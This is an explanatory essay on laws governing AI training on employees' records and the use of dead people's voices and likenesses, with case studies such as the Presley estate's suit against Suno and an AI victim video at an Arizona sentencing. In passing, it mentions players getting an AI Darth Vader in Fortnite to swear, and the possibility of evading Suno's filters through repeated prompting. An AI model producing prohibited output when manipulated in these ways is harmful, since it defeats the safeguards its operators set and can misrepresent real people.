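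Washington State Representative Mary Fosse says her state's law lets employers treat workers' messages "like scrap metal they can sell to AI labs". Her proposed Worker Data Privacy Act would restrict employers' sale or transfer of these messages for AI training. Wilkins (2026), drawing on the Seattle Times, reports in *Politicians Scrambling to Ban Companies From Training AI on Your Work Emails* that the bill would also cover de-identified records and models that employers train for themselves. If the bill passed, selling covered records on the terms that Spirit's unions accepted would be unlawful.

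Covering de-identified data would spare workers from having to prove that de-identification had failed. It also addresses the objection that an anonymous archive can still be used to train an agent to do someone's job. Employers will probably object most to the rule on internal models. A small company that fine-tunes an assistant on its old support tickets poses much less danger than one that sells every email to a stranger, but a strict ban would treat them alike. The bill's reach will depend on its definitions and exceptions. A bankrupt employer might argue that federal bankruptcy law allows it to sell the data despite the bill.

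The proposal had not become law by early December 2026, and the legislature next meets in January 2027. Washington also has no general privacy law, as GeekWire's *Washington state pioneered a privacy model for the nation* reports.

An earlier bill shows that union support may not be enough. The Washington State Legislature's *House Bill 1672* (2025), which Fosse co-sponsored, dealt with electronic monitoring and automated decisions about staff. It did not pass the House in 2025, and legislators brought back a revised version in 2026. According to Williams Kastner's *Washington Advances Bills Regulating Employer Use of AI and Electronic Monitoring* (2026), that version would limit how private employers monitor staff and require them to give notice when they collect personal data. The notice requirement might have forced an employer to disclose software like Meta's, but it protects workers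 much less than a ban on training would.

### Checks before using or selling work records

An employer, a buyer or a union officer can use these checks before any records reach a model:

- Find out whose words are in the archive. It will include contractors, customers and people outside the company who wrote to its staff, and the employer may not own what they wrote.
- Find out where those people work. Records from Europe, California or Illinois may need separate treatment or have to stay out.
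- Read the notices, client contracts and union agreements that applied when people wrote the messages. A policy on monitoring is weak evidence that anyone expected training.
- Remove whole categories first, including medical, disciplinary and identity records, legal advice and messages about union activity. Do this before relying on software to find names.
- Leave out the audio of calls if transcripts will do.
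- Have someone the buyer did not choose try to re-identify a sample, using current AI models and what former colleagues would know. Agree beforehand what success rate would stop the transfer.
- State whether the model is internal or commercial, and require a new decision before that changes.
- Give the workers or their union a right to enforce the promises, and bind anyone who later gets the data. The 2026 screen agreement does something similar when a studio sells an actor's replica.
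- Set a date for deleting the records, and decide who will check that it happened.

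## Who can consent for a person who has died

Some of the employee records in Spirit's archive were decades old, so they probably describe people who have since died. Their families had no obvious legal right to a say in the sale. Families can do more about a voice or a face where the law recognises a posthumous right of publicity, which passes to heirs or buyers at death. States differ on who has this right and how long it lasts, and some don't recognise it.

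Anyone who wants to use a dead person's voice, or to stop someone else from using it, can work through these steps:

1. Find out where the person was domiciled at death. Domicile means their permanent home, which may not be where they died.
2. Check whether the law there recognises a posthumous right for someone who died on that date.
3. Check whether that right covers this person and the planned use.
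4. Work out when the right expires.
5. Find out who holds it now. Read the contracts the person signed while alive, then the will, and use the inheritance rules only if neither deals with the right.

A freelancer's copyright in a recording or an article normally passes to their heirs and lasts for 70 years after death, so an AI developer may also need a copyright licence from the heirs to train on it. If an employer owned the copyright in a staff member's recordings and emails, it still owns it after the person dies, and the family has no copyright to license.

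### Marilyn Monroe's two homes

Monroe died in August 1962 at the Los Angeles house she had bought that year. She still kept a furnished apartment and staff in New York, where she had signed her will. The will did not mention rights to her name or image. It left most of the remainder of her estate to her acting coach, Lee Strasberg, and about a quarter to her psychiatrist.

The federal appeals court ruling in *Milton H. Greene Archives, Inc. v. Marilyn Monroe LLC* (Wardlaw, 2012) describes how the executor of Monroe's will persuaded California's tax authorities that her home was New York. He sent them sworn statements from her housekeeper, her former secretary, her publicist and a close friend, who said she had meant to return there. This spared nearly all of her estate from California inheritance tax, and it paid only $777.63.

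In 2005 the company that had taken over the assets of Marilyn Monroe's estate got into lawsuits with two photographers' archives that sold pictures of her. California had created a posthumous right over a person's likeness in 1984, but New York still had none. In May 2007 a trial judge ruled against the company because Monroe could not have left anyone a right that did not exist when she died. Within four months, California's legislature changed the law to declare that the right had existed at death, even for people who died before 1985, and could pass under a will's general clause for leftover property.

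That helped the company only if Monroe had been domiciled in California, so the company began to argue that she had. For about forty years, her executors had told courts and tax authorities that she had not, and they had relied on New York law to defeat a woman who claimed to be Monroe's daughter. Wardlaw held the company to the executors' earlier position under judicial estoppel, which generally stops a party from winning one case with an argument and then another with the opposite argument. The court therefore did not have to decide where Monroe had been domiciled. A claim under Indiana's statute also failed, because Indiana applies the law of a person's home to decide what they could leave in a will.

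Monroe's estate earned $27 million in 2011, according to *Marilyn Monroe's Image is Cast Into the Public Domain*, by the law professor Tyler Ochoa (2012). The case is a warning to heirs who want to save tax by choosing a parent's home state. A company trying to establish a dead person's domicile can start with the tax and probate papers.

A dead person's domicile does not always determine which state's law applies. In *Experience Hendrix LLC v. James Marshall Hendrix Foundation* (2007), the Ninth Circuit applied New York law to the guitarist Jimi Hendrix, and his family's company lost. Washington State then extended its statute to dead people wherever they had lived, and in 2014 the same court accepted this for sales made inside the state. A company that sells across the country should therefore also check the law where its customers are.

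### What four states protect

An ordinary worker's family has a much better chance of having a say over a dead relative's voice or likeness in Tennessee or Illinois than in New York or California. The New York State Legislature's *N.Y. Civil Rights Law Section 50-F* and the California Legislature's *AB-1836 Use of likeness* (2024) protect people whose name, voice or likeness had commercial value when they died or because they died. Tennessee's statute, reproduced in Rothman's Roadmap to the Right of Publicity's *Ensuring Likeness, Voice, and Image Security Act of 2024* (2024), doesn't require commercial value. Neither does Illinois's law, which the Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 103-0836* amended from January 2025.

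| | New York | California | Tennessee | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Term after death | 40 years | 70 years | 10 years, then until two years pass without commercial use | 50 years |
| Deaths covered | Since 29 May 2021 | Any in the past 70 years | Any date, if the right has not lapsed | Since January 1999 |
| Persons covered | New York residents with commercial value; only performers under the replica rule | People with commercial value | Everyone | Everyone |
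| Registration by heirs | Needed before they can sue over a use | Needed before they can recover damages for a use | None | None |
| Where the replica rule applies | Films, videos, sound recordings and live music | Expressive films, videos and sound recordings | Any voice or likeness made available to the public, and cloning tools | Recordings and videos made available to the public |
| Must the user know the replica is unauthorised? | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
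| Minimum damages | $2,000 | $750, or $10,000 for a replica in an expressive work | None | $1,000 |

The source for the Illinois minimum is Rothman's Roadmap to the Right of Publicity, an online guide by the law professor Jennifer Rothman. Tennessee sets no minimum for the heirs, but it makes unauthorised use a misdemeanour as well as grounds for a lawsuit.

Under New York's old rule, a producer could put an unauthorised replica of a dead actor in a film and avoid liability by stating in the credits that nobody had authorised it. The New York State Senate's *An act to amend the civil rights law* (2025) removed this option. It also extended the rule from fictional roles and live music to films, videos and sound recordings generally. The amendment deleted an exclusion from the definition of a replica for new recordings that only imitated a voice, which was much like the copyright rule that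 defeated part of Lehrman and Sage's case. The changes took effect on 11 December 2025, according to the law firm Mitchell Silberberg & Knupp. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York State of Mind* (2026) also describes them as broadening the law.

California's older rule covered products and advertising but exempted films. AB 1836 added a separate rule for replicas in expressive works. Rothman's Roadmap to the Right of Publicity explains that an early version of the bill covered only replicas related to the work the person had done. The final text has no such limit, so a studio would also need consent to cast a replica of a dead tennis champion as a detective.

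In both states, a studio could also argue that a replica in a film falls outside the statute, because a closing provision limits liability to uses connected with products, services or advertising. That wording predates the wider replica rules. Courts will probably resist this reading, since it would leave the replica rules with little effect, but heirs should expect studios to raise it.

All four states allow uses in news, satire, criticism and biographical works, including partly fictionalized ones. California, Tennessee and Illinois withdraw the biographical exception if the replica gives a false impression that the person took part, though in California and Tennessee the impression must be intentional. New York has no such condition, but its exception for portraying performers as themselves excludes live musical performances. A producer could therefore put a dead singer's replica in a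 film about the singer's life, but would need consent to use it in a concert tour.

Tennessee's term can be the shortest or the longest of the four. Rothman's Roadmap to the Right of Publicity notes that the right could last indefinitely if commercial use continues, and an old recording on sale counts as use. An audiobook that stays in print could therefore keep its narrator's voice protected for a century. Training videos on a company's server would not count as commercial use, so the right to an unknown worker's voice could end after 12 years. The federal NO FAKES Act would also make the right last longer if use continues.

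Illinois applies its 50-year term to commercial uses. Its separate ban on distributing unauthorised replicas has no stated end date, although a court would probably hesitate to enforce it forever.

None of the four statutes mentions training, so a developer whose model produces nobody's recognisable voice has little to fear from them.

### Places where the right ends at death

Wisconsin's privacy statute restricts commercial use of a person's identity only while that person is alive. In several other states, neither the legislature nor the highest court has settled whether the right to control such use survives death. New York was the most important state without a posthumous right until it passed a law in 2021, but Marilyn Monroe died too early for her estate to be covered.

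Britain has no right of publicity to pass on to heirs. When the executors of Princess Diana's estate sued an American company over souvenir dolls and plates, an appeals court in California applied British law and rejected their right of publicity claim. A British narrator's family would have to rely on a contract, copyright or the rights performers have in recordings of their performances.

European data protection law protects only living people's personal data. A call-centre worker in Hamburg could object to the use of their recorded calls while alive, but that protection ends when they die. The law still protects living customers on the same recordings, so data protection rules still apply to the employer's archive. German law also lets heirs control commercial uses of a person's image and other aspects of their personality for ten years after death.

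The GDPR leaves countries free to make their own rules about dead people's data, and several have:

- Denmark applies its data protection rules for ten years after death.
- France lets people leave instructions about what should happen to their data, and gives heirs limited rights if they left none.
- Spain lets relatives and heirs ask for access, correction or deletion, unless the dead person forbade it.
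- Italy lets people with a personal interest or a family reason worth protecting exercise the dead person's data rights.

For ten years after an employee dies, a company in Denmark still needs a legal basis to train AI on the employee's recordings, while most American families have no comparable protection.

Denmark also plans a wider right over digital imitations. The European Commission's *Denmark's proposed copyright rules on deepfakes* (2026) describes an earlier draft, which would require consent before anyone publishes a realistic imitation of a person's appearance or voice. According to the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026), the protection would last 50 years after death and cover everyone, including foreigners. People could report unauthorised imitations to online platforms as illegal content. Satire and social criticism would remain lawful unless they amounted to misinformation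 that seriously endangered other people's rights or interests.

The draft covers publishing an imitation but not making one, as Mondaq's *The Danish Copyright Act* notes, so it would not stop an employer from training a model or keeping a voice clone for its own use.

The Danish proposal can't be relied on yet. Verfassungsblog's *Copyrighting Voice and Image* (2026) gave 31 March 2026 as the expected start date, and a later draft said 1 July. Euronews' *Denmark introduces bill to protect people’s faces and voices from deepfakes* (2026) reports that the government introduced a bill only in October. B.T.'s *Kulturminister vil forbyde at dele AI-kopier af personer* (2026) reports that the culture minister, Zenia Stampe, hoped it would come into force at the new year.

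### Finding the holder

In New York and California, people can sell or license the rights to their voice and likeness while alive, and their heirs receive only what is left. For example, a narrator who had validly sold all rights to their voice to a publisher could not leave those rights to a daughter. A company should therefore ask for old contracts before it negotiates with a family.

If no contract determines who holds the right, the will does, even if it doesn't mention voices or likenesses. In both states, a clause leaving "the rest of my estate" to a brother normally gives him the right.

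Without a will, the right goes to relatives, and states differ on which relatives qualify. New York uses its ordinary inheritance rules, which include brothers and sisters. California includes only a spouse, children, grandchildren and parents. Illinois ends the right if the person never transferred it in writing and leaves no living spouse, parent, child or grandchild, according to the Illinois General Assembly. Suppose an unmarried, childless trainer dies after both parents, leaving only a sister. In New York, the sister could inherit the right if it existed. In California or Illinois, she would need a will that left it to her.

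When actors' union agreements apply, SAG-AFTRA may be able to decide if nobody can find a representative. Most workers have no such fallback.

### When heirs disagree

In California, consent must come from heirs who together hold more than half of the right, unless the dead person arranged something else. If an actor leaves a husband and two children, the husband gets half and each child gets a quarter. The husband needs at least one child's agreement to license a replica, and the two children can't license one without him.

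New York has a similar rule when there is no will, but sets the threshold at 51%. If two brothers hold equal shares, neither can authorize a replica without the other. The same threshold applies to suing, so they may also have to agree before they can stop a company that makes a replica without asking.

Illinois lets anyone who holds an interest in the right exercise or enforce it after the person's death. For example, a daughter who shares the right with her brother can sue a company even if he would rather take its money. She may also be able to license a replica that he opposes, though she must act in good faith towards him and share the proceeds. Tennessee's statute has no majority rule. In either state, a cautious company would get every heir's signature, because finding another heir usually costs much less than withdrawing a finished film.

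### What a will or contract can forbid

Robin Williams, who died in 2014, left the rights to his name and likeness to a charity, the Windfall Foundation. His trust restricted their use for 25 years, until August 2039. Lawyers who commented on the trust said the restriction would prevent a studio from inserting him into a new film or staging a hologram of him. The restriction may also have reduced the tax on his estate.

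A sentence in a will such as "I don't want to be cloned" may not be legally binding, so whoever inherits the right to control the person's voice or likeness could ignore it. A trust gives that right to someone with a legal duty to follow the person's instructions. The person making the trust can also choose trustees who won't profit from ignoring those instructions.

A narrator who wants to allow some uses could write: "My trustee may license my existing recordings, but may not allow anyone to train a model on them or make a replica of my voice." The ban on replicas would bind the trustee wherever the law recognises a posthumous right, but the ban on training would do so only for recordings whose copyright the narrator owned. The will should also say when the restrictions end and who can take the trustee to court for ignoring them, because without such a person the trustee may go unchallenged.

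A will cannot create a right that the law does not recognise, as Monroe's estate discovered. It also cannot override the exceptions for satire and biography, or bind an employer that already owns the recordings. Workers have a better chance of limiting an employer by contract. The contract can say that any permission to make a replica ends when the worker dies, and that the voice model must then be deleted. Such a term works even in Wisconsin. The family should make sure that the estate or a named person can enforce it.

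### Two deaths, three uses

Suppose a well-known audiobook narrator whose permanent home was in Brooklyn dies in a New York hospital in March 2026. New York's posthumous right would not apply if that home had been in New Jersey. The narrator never sold the rights to their voice, and their will leaves everything to a sister.

The narrator's voice had commercial value, so the sister holds the right until March 2066. An advertiser that wants to use the voice needs the sister's consent. She should register her claim with New York's secretary of state immediately, because she can't sue over anything a company does before she registers.

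A new audiobook is a harder case because New York exempts entertainment from its rule on products and advertising. The sister has to rely on the replica rule, which covers only people who regularly acted, sang, danced or played an instrument for a living. A narrator who gave every character a different voice has a good claim to have been an actor, but the claim is weaker if the narrator read only tax guides, and a publisher could then argue that it needs nobody's permission for the replica.

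Suppose a call-centre trainer who isn't a public figure dies after fifteen years with a company. The company owns hundreds of hours of the trainer's recorded classes and sample calls, but the trainer never signed anything about AI. The company wants to train a speech model on the recordings, use a replica of the trainer's voice to answer customers, and give staff a coaching tool that speaks in the same voice.

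| Use | Narrator in New York | Trainer in New York or California | Trainer in Tennessee or Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training a general model | The copyright owner, unless training is fair use | Probably nobody | Probably nobody |
| Replica heard by the public | The sister, if the rules above cover the use | Probably nobody | The heirs, if people can identify the voice |
| Internal tool | Perhaps the sister | Probably nobody | In Illinois, probably nobody; in Tennessee, perhaps the heirs |

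In New York and California, the trainer's family would have to show that the voice had commercial value at the time of death or because of it. They could argue that the company's wish to clone the voice proves this. The company would answer that it valued the trainer's knowledge and could have used any clear voice. The company probably has the better argument, at least until unknown people can regularly sell their voices for cloning.

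In Illinois and Tennessee, the family does not have to prove commercial value. The dispute would be about whether people can recognize the trainer's voice. Callers who never met the trainer may not, but former colleagues could. The company would weaken its case if it gave the replica the trainer's name.

State laws treat the internal tool differently. Illinois's rules cover public uses, so they probably do not apply to a staff-only tool. New York's replica rule does not require publication, so the narrator's sister would have an argument if an employer used the narrator's voice in an internal safety video. The employer would point to the clause limiting liability to products, services and advertising. Tennessee's rule on cloning tools also does not require the tool to be offered to the public, so a supplier that knowingly provides software mainly designed to reproduce the dead trainer's voice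 could be liable even if only the trainer's old team hears it.

Illinois's biometric law adds some uncertainty about AI training because it lets an authorised representative sign the release for a voiceprint but does not mention people who have died. A company that plans to measure the trainer's voice would be wise to ask the family for consent.

### Owners, wishes or a time limit

Most American laws on posthumous rights treat heirs as owners. The practical argument for this is that a dead person can't negotiate or sue, so someone else has to be able to. Relatives usually knew the person and may suffer most from a bad replica. If nobody owned the right, the money would go to whichever company copied the voice first.

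Ownership can also pass to people or organizations with little connection to the person who died. Strasberg married Anna after Monroe's death, and she inherited his share of the estate. The psychiatrist left her share to a children's clinic in London. By 2001, Strasberg's widow and the clinic controlled Monroe's image.

Treating a person's voice and likeness as property also brings taxes. After Michael Jackson died, the American tax authorities argued that his image and likeness were worth about $161 million. In 2021 a court valued them at about $4 million. Even at the lower value, an estate may owe tax on what a voice could have earned, which is a problem for an heir who would rather leave it unused.

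European law has traditionally treated voice and image as part of someone's personality, to protect their dignity. Verfassungsblog points out that Denmark's approach would make voice and image intellectual property that people might transfer and exploit commercially. This could help an heir who wants to license a replica, but also a company that persuades a worker to sign the right away.

Following the person's recorded wishes leaves the decision to the person whose voice it is, rather than to distant heirs. But most people leave no instructions about replicas, and a will made ten years ago probably didn't anticipate voice cloning. Instructions that last too long can also do harm. For example, a singer's ban on replicas might prevent grandchildren from restoring a damaged recording that the singer would have loved to save.

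Others would let the right end at death or soon after. California's highest court ruled in 1979 that it ended at death, after the family of Bela Lugosi, who played Dracula, sued over merchandise with his likeness. Ending the right early would leave historians, film-makers and satirists with fewer heirs to ask for permission, and the exceptions in current statutes don't remove the risk of a lawsuit. It also seems unlikely that anyone becomes a narrator because a grandchild might license the voice 70 years later. The case for ending the right early is stronger for a film about a dead president than for an employer that clones a trainer who has just died.

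The best compromise would probably start with the person's instructions. If they left none, close relatives could refuse a replica for a fairly short period, perhaps ten or twenty years, whether or not the voice had commercial value. A company would need stronger evidence that the person would have wanted a new performance than that they wanted old recordings to stay on sale. Heirs of famous performers would lose some income, but families like the trainer's could refuse a replica, which New York and California law does not let them do.

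## Replicas of the dead in practice and in court

A performer who agrees to a replica before dying leaves less room for dispute than one who leaves no instructions. But nobody can approve in advance every sentence a replica might speak, and other performers may lose work to it. Both problems arose with the replica of Darth Vader's voice.

### Darth Vader in a video game

James Earl Jones, who had voiced Darth Vader since 1977, agreed in his last years to let Lucasfilm, the company behind Star Wars, recreate the voice from his old recordings. The Ukrainian company Respeecher did this for the 2022 series *Obi-Wan Kenobi*. Its software turns one person's speech into another person's voice, so someone still has to act the lines.

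James Earl Jones, the voice of Darth Vader, died in September 2024. The following May, Epic Games added a Vader to its game Fortnite that could talk with players. A Google language model wrote the replies and ElevenLabs' software spoke them in Jones's voice, with no actor performing them. Jones's family approved, saying he had always wanted fans of all ages to keep experiencing the character. Players soon got Vader to swear, and Epic quickly changed the game to stop it.

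SAG-AFTRA filed a charge with the federal labour board that month against Llama Productions, an Epic subsidiary. The union accepted that members and their estates could license replicas, but complained that the company had replaced union work without notice or bargaining, because other actors had been paid to imitate Jones in earlier games. Jones and his family could consent to the use of his voice, but not on behalf of those actors. The charge does not seem to have led to a ruling. The union's new games contract, which members approved two months later, set a minimum price for replicas that talk in real time.

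### Roles and voices that estates have licensed

Val Kilmer accepted a part as a priest in *As Deep as the Grave*, a film about archaeologists in the American Southwest, but was too ill to film it. After he died in April 2025, the film-makers used AI to create his performance, with the support of his estate and his daughter Mercedes. They say they followed SAG-AFTRA's rules and paid the estate, but haven't published the amount.

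Kilmer's family had better evidence of his wishes than most families do. He had chosen this role, and in 2021 he had worked with a software company to recreate the voice that throat cancer had damaged. But his agreement to act the part did not mean he agreed to let software act it instead.

Other estates license only a voice. In 2024 ElevenLabs added the voices of Judy Garland, James Dean, Burt Reynolds and Laurence Olivier to an app that reads text aloud, under deals with their estates. Gene Wilder's voice has also been licensed. The fees are generally private, so an heir who gets an offer has little to compare it with. Reading aloud is one of the less troubling uses, because a listener who hears Garland read a news article knows she did not write it.

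### George Carlin, Peter Cushing and Martin Luther King Jr.

In January 2024 the comedy podcast Dudesy released an hour-long special called *George Carlin: I'm Glad I'm Dead*. Its hosts said an AI had studied the work of Carlin, who died in 2008, and produced new material in his voice. His estate sued within weeks over the copying of his routines and the use of his identity. A spokeswoman for one host then said the other host had written all the jokes. In April the podcasters settled, agreeing to take the special down permanently and not to use Carlin's voice or likeness again without the estate's approval. Neither side disclosed any payment.

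The case settled, so no court decided whether the special was lawful. If a person wrote the jokes, the claim that a model had learned from Carlin's routines would have been much weaker, but the claim over his voice would have remained. This is one reason for heirs to plead the two claims separately.

Lucasfilm had permission from Peter Cushing's estate to recreate the actor, who died in 1994, in the 2016 film *Rogue One*. It placed his face over a performance by the actor Guy Henry. Tyburn Film Productions said Cushing had promised in 1993 that nobody would recreate his appearance with special effects without Tyburn's consent. Britain has no right of publicity, so Tyburn argued unjust enrichment, a rule that can make someone hand over a benefit gained unfairly at another's expense. In September 2024 a High Court judge refused to dismiss the claim without a trial, because the law was still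 developing and the facts needed fuller investigation. He did not say that Tyburn was likely to win, but the dispute gives studios a reason to ask executors what the dead person had already promised to others.

OpenAI's video app Sora, launched in September 2025, required living people to agree before users could put them in videos, but it let users depict dead public figures. Some users made demeaning videos of Martin Luther King Jr., and his daughter Bernice King publicly asked people to stop. On 16 October, OpenAI and King's estate announced that the company had paused videos of him. OpenAI said that depicting historical figures served strong free speech interests, but that families should ultimately control how others use their relatives' likenesses. It let representatives of other dead public figures ask for the same treatment.

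Under this policy, families had to find the videos themselves and then make a request. The policy also went further than many statutes in one respect, because a company can honour a family's request even where the law would protect a satirical video.

### The Presley estate's suit against Suno

Elvis Presley Enterprises and other rights holders sued the music generator Suno under Tennessee's ELVIS Act in a federal court in California on 6 November 2026. Costa (2026), in *Elvis Presley Enterprises Sues Suno Over Cloned Voice Under Tennessee's ELVIS Act*, calls the suit one of the first major cases under that law. Presley died in Memphis in 1977, and Tennessee's rule on continued commercial use has kept his posthumous right in force.

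The suit makes separate claims about Suno's training data and its models' output. *Elvis Presley Enterprises claims Suno violated Tennessee’s ELVIS Act* (So, 2026) reports the plaintiffs' claims that Suno trained on copyrighted works without permission, bypassed measures meant to prevent copying, and removed or altered copyright information. They count 859 works, some of which belong to a second group of rights holders. They also say that users can generate songs in a voice "readily identifiable" as Presley's, which they claim breaches both the ELVIS Act and Tennessee's judge-made right of publicity.

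Almost 50 recordings accompany the Presley estate's complaint against Suno. The complaint describes Presley's identity as "stored on servers and harnessed by Suno", which resembles the musician Jason Isbell's argument that Suno's model contains artists' identities. Vermeer (2026), in *Elvis Presley Enterprises Takes Suno to Court Under Tennessee's ELVIS Act*, considers the Presley case more concrete because a court can play the songs. That seems right, since the estate can win its claim over his voice without proving what the model's parameters contain.

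Suno responded that it does not allow prompts for specific artists' names or songs, and that outside companies help it screen uploaded audio and lyrics (Henderson, 2026, *Elvis Presley estate shakes up licensing, copyright lawsuit against AI music generator*). The recordings may show that these safeguards failed, but the court will need to know how someone produced them. A song produced by a plain request for 1950s rock and roll would be much worse for Suno than one that took repeated attempts to evade its filters.

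Suno also has possible defences under the ELVIS Act. It can answer the rule on cloning tools by saying that most of its users make songs that sound like nobody in particular, and the rule on publishing a voice by denying that it knew it lacked permission. The complaint rules out the second defence from November onwards, but not for earlier songs.

The copyright claims could bring in more money. On 23 October, companies that own much of Presley's music sued Anthropic for $41 million over the alleged use of 274 songs to train its models. That is about $150,000 per song, the most a US court can award per work without proof of actual loss. At that rate, Suno would owe about $129 million for 859 works, but only if it lost on every work and had infringed wilfully. Hetzscholdt (2026) notes in *Elvis & Eminem v. Suno* that the courts have yet to test the claims about where the training data came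 from. The plaintiffs want a full record of that data and an order to destroy unauthorised copies, including those in datasets.

### State v. Horcasitas

The first American appeals court ruling on an AI replica of a crime victim at sentencing came in a case where the victim's family wanted the replica. On 13 November 2021 Gabriel Horcasitas shot Christopher Pelkey at a red light in Arizona, after Pelkey got out of his truck and walked towards Horcasitas's car. A jury found Horcasitas guilty, but a court set the verdicts aside because prosecutors had withheld text messages from Pelkey's phone. A second jury convicted him of manslaughter in 2025.

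Since the first trial, Pelkey's sister, Stacey Wales, had been thinking about what to say at sentencing. When she tried to write her statement, she kept imagining what her brother would say, according to OPB's *After an Arizona man was shot, an AI video of him addresses* (2025). She wrote a script for him, and her family used photographs and a YouTube video to create a replica that could speak it. Arizona lets victims give statements in any digital format, the family's lawyer told the Associated Press in a story carried by Copper Courier.

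The replica first said that AI had recreated it from Pelkey's picture and voice. It told the court that the video was a true representation of who he had been. It told Horcasitas that in another life the two "could have been friends", and added, "I believe in forgiveness and in God who forgives". The video also contained real footage of Pelkey. The video was one part of a long hearing at which ten relatives and friends spoke. Nearly 50 people had also written to the court, according to Law360's *AI Video Pushes Boundaries Of Victim Impact Statements*.

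The judge, Todd Lang, said, "I loved that AI." He called the forgiveness genuine and said it reflected the character that others had described. According to PetaPixel's *Slain Man’s AI-Generated Avatar Delivered a First-of-its-Kind Victim Statement in Court* (2025), Lang told the family that although they had demanded the maximum sentence, they had let Pelkey speak "from his heart as you saw it". He added, "I didn't hear him asking for the maximum sentence."

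Lang then sentenced Horcasitas to 10.5 years for manslaughter, the longest term available. Prosecutors had asked for nine and the defence for seven. Horcasitas had also pleaded guilty to endangerment, for which he got more than two years. Prosecutors wanted him to serve the two sentences one after the other, but Lang let him serve them at the same time, so his total was shorter than the one they had requested. It is therefore hard to tell whether the video hurt Horcasitas by making his victim more vivid or helped him by appearing to show the victim forgiving him.

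Horcasitas appealed, arguing that such a lifelike replica carried "undue emotional weight" and gave invented words an authority they did not deserve. His lawyer had not objected at the hearing, so he had to show fundamental error, which is much harder than showing ordinary error. The State answered that the video was reliable because Wales had been close to her brother and believed he would have said these things, and because they were consistent with a statement Pelkey had written himself, which his brother read in court. The State and the family also said the video was clearly credited as Wales's work, according to Mealey's *Admissibility Of AI Video Of Homicide Victim At Issue In Arizona Appeal* (2026).

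On 30 September 2026 three judges of the Arizona Court of Appeals upheld the conviction but threw out the manslaughter sentence. Bot Mutiny's *AI Victim Video Voids Arizona Manslaughter Sentence* (2026) quotes their reasons at length. The judges compared the video with photographs of a murdered police officer's children at his grave, which Arizona's highest court had thought came close to the limit in an earlier case, *State v. Rose*. The photographs recorded something that happened, whereas the video showed Pelkey's thoughts as his sister imagined them.

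The judges' main objection was that the video "erases the interpretive distance" between what a family believes and what the victim thought. A judge who hears a sister say that her brother would have forgiven his killer knows whose belief it is and can decide how much weight to give it. In the video, a figure with the brother's face and voice expressed that belief. The replica's opening explanation did not solve this, because the replica then called itself a true representation of him, and the judges wrote that "No disclaimer could cure that error". They did not object to the real footage.

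They could not say exactly how the video had affected the sentence, but Lang's remarks convinced them that it had. They concluded that this made the sentencing fundamentally unfair.

Wales disputes that the video dominated the hearing. She told Gault (2026), in *Her AI-Generated Video Swayed the Judge*, that Lang spoke for about half an hour and mentioned the video once, though the opinion quotes several references to it. She made the video to sway the judge, and thinks victims' families should have every opportunity to convey a whole life in a two-hour hearing. Lang will also handle the resentencing, which had no date as of early October. Wales plans to read the same script herself.

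The ruling makes a difference even if the same judge hears the same words, because they will now come from Wales, and Horcasitas's lawyer can point out that they are hers. The opinion concerns sentencing, where a person's liberty is at stake, so it does not prevent an Arizona family from showing such a video at a memorial service.

Before the appeal, Cassell (2025) argued in *Should a Killer's Victim Be Able to "Speak" at a Sentencing* that courts should generally allow AI statements. He wrote that they help a judge see the victim as a unique person, much as the photographs and video that families already show do. The court allowed real footage of Pelkey that served this purpose, so the case for the invented speech is weaker.

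### Whether a family can lend the dead new words

The law lets heirs decide whether a company may use a dead person's voice, but having that right doesn't mean they know what the person would have said. Licensing a replica to advertise a bank is a business decision for the heirs to make. If the replica says the dead person trusted that bank, the heirs are also vouching for a claim they may not know is true.

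Few people can challenge a family whose replica misrepresents a dead relative. In the United States and Britain, people usually can't sue for libel on behalf of the dead. When the heirs have approved the words, the people with the right to object have already agreed to them. Horcasitas could object only because the words had affected his sentence.

Wales was unusually careful. O’Grady (2026), in *‘Digital resurrection’ leaves legal, moral questions to the living*, reports that she told a panel at Harvard in October 2026 that she had left out anything she wasn't sure her brother would say. She did not know whether he would have forgiven Horcasitas or what sentence he would have asked for, so she scripted neither forgiveness nor a request for a particular sentence. But even a careful script can't control what people infer from hearing a dead man speak. Lang heard "obvious forgiveness of Mr.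 Horcasitas" in a general remark about believing in forgiveness. He also noticed that the replica had not asked for the maximum sentence and treated this as Pelkey's choice, though Wales herself wanted the maximum.

Some replicas avoid much of this problem by using the person's own words.

| Replica | Who agreed | Who chose the words |
|---|---|---|
| Agatha Christie teaching a BBC Maestro writing course, 2025 | Her estate | Christie, in her writings and interviews |
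| Anthony Bourdain in the documentary *Roadrunner*, 2021 | Disputed | Bourdain, in an email |
| Christopher Pelkey in court, 2025 | His family | His sister |
| Joaquin Oliver, killed in the Parkland school shooting, in a 2025 interview | His parents | An AI model |
| Darth Vader in Fortnite, 2025 | Jones, for the voice; his family, for the game | An AI model |

A replica can cause trouble even when it speaks a person's own words, because the person may have written them for a different audience. The director of *Roadrunner* used AI to have Bourdain, a chef and broadcaster, read aloud an email he had sent to a friend. The film did not tell viewers that AI had generated the reading. The director said he had checked with Bourdain's widow and literary executor, but the widow publicly denied saying that Bourdain would have been fine with it.

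The greatest difficulty comes when a model composes the words as it goes. Oliver's parents could not have read his replica's answers in advance, and Jones's family could not have known what a teenager would get Vader to say. Kathleen Coleman, a classicist on the Harvard panel, objected even to scripts, because the living control them completely and "Nobody is ever completely predictable."

The further a replica departs from what the person said or wrote, the more evidence of the person's wishes a family should need. A replica that reads out an old letter needs little more than a note telling the audience that AI made the voice. If relatives want to express a new opinion on something that matters, the honest course is to give it in their own names. A contract can help by listing approved texts and requiring fresh consent for anything else.

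### What people say they want

Surveys suggest that most people don't want a replica of themselves. In 2020 the design studio Whatever asked 1,030 people whether they would let anyone "resurrect" them after death using their personal data and AI or computer graphics, and 63% said no.

The legal scholar Masaki Iwasaki asked 222 Americans about a hypothetical case in which a woman in her twenties dies in a car accident and a company offers to create a digital version of her. 58% thought this acceptable if she had agreed to it before she died, compared with 3% if she had refused. About 40% thought it unacceptable even with her consent, and 59% did not want a digital version made of themselves.

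These results support requiring consent before anyone makes a replica, because a person who left no instructions is more likely to have objected than agreed. But both surveys asked about recreating a whole person, probably for company or comfort. Someone who would object to becoming a chatbot might not mind a replica of their voice finishing the last chapter of an audiobook, so the figures are a poor guide to people's views on work recordings. People can also change their minds with experience. After making the video of her brother, Wales recorded her own voice so that her family could use it later, according to OPB.

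### Biography, satire and mourning

The free speech argument is strongest when the dead person is the subject of the work. Historians and film-makers need to be able to portray people less kindly than their heirs would like, and an heir who can refuse a replica can demand changes to the script. A family might license a tribute to a man but refuse an honest film about his cruelty. This is partly why the statutes make exceptions for biography.

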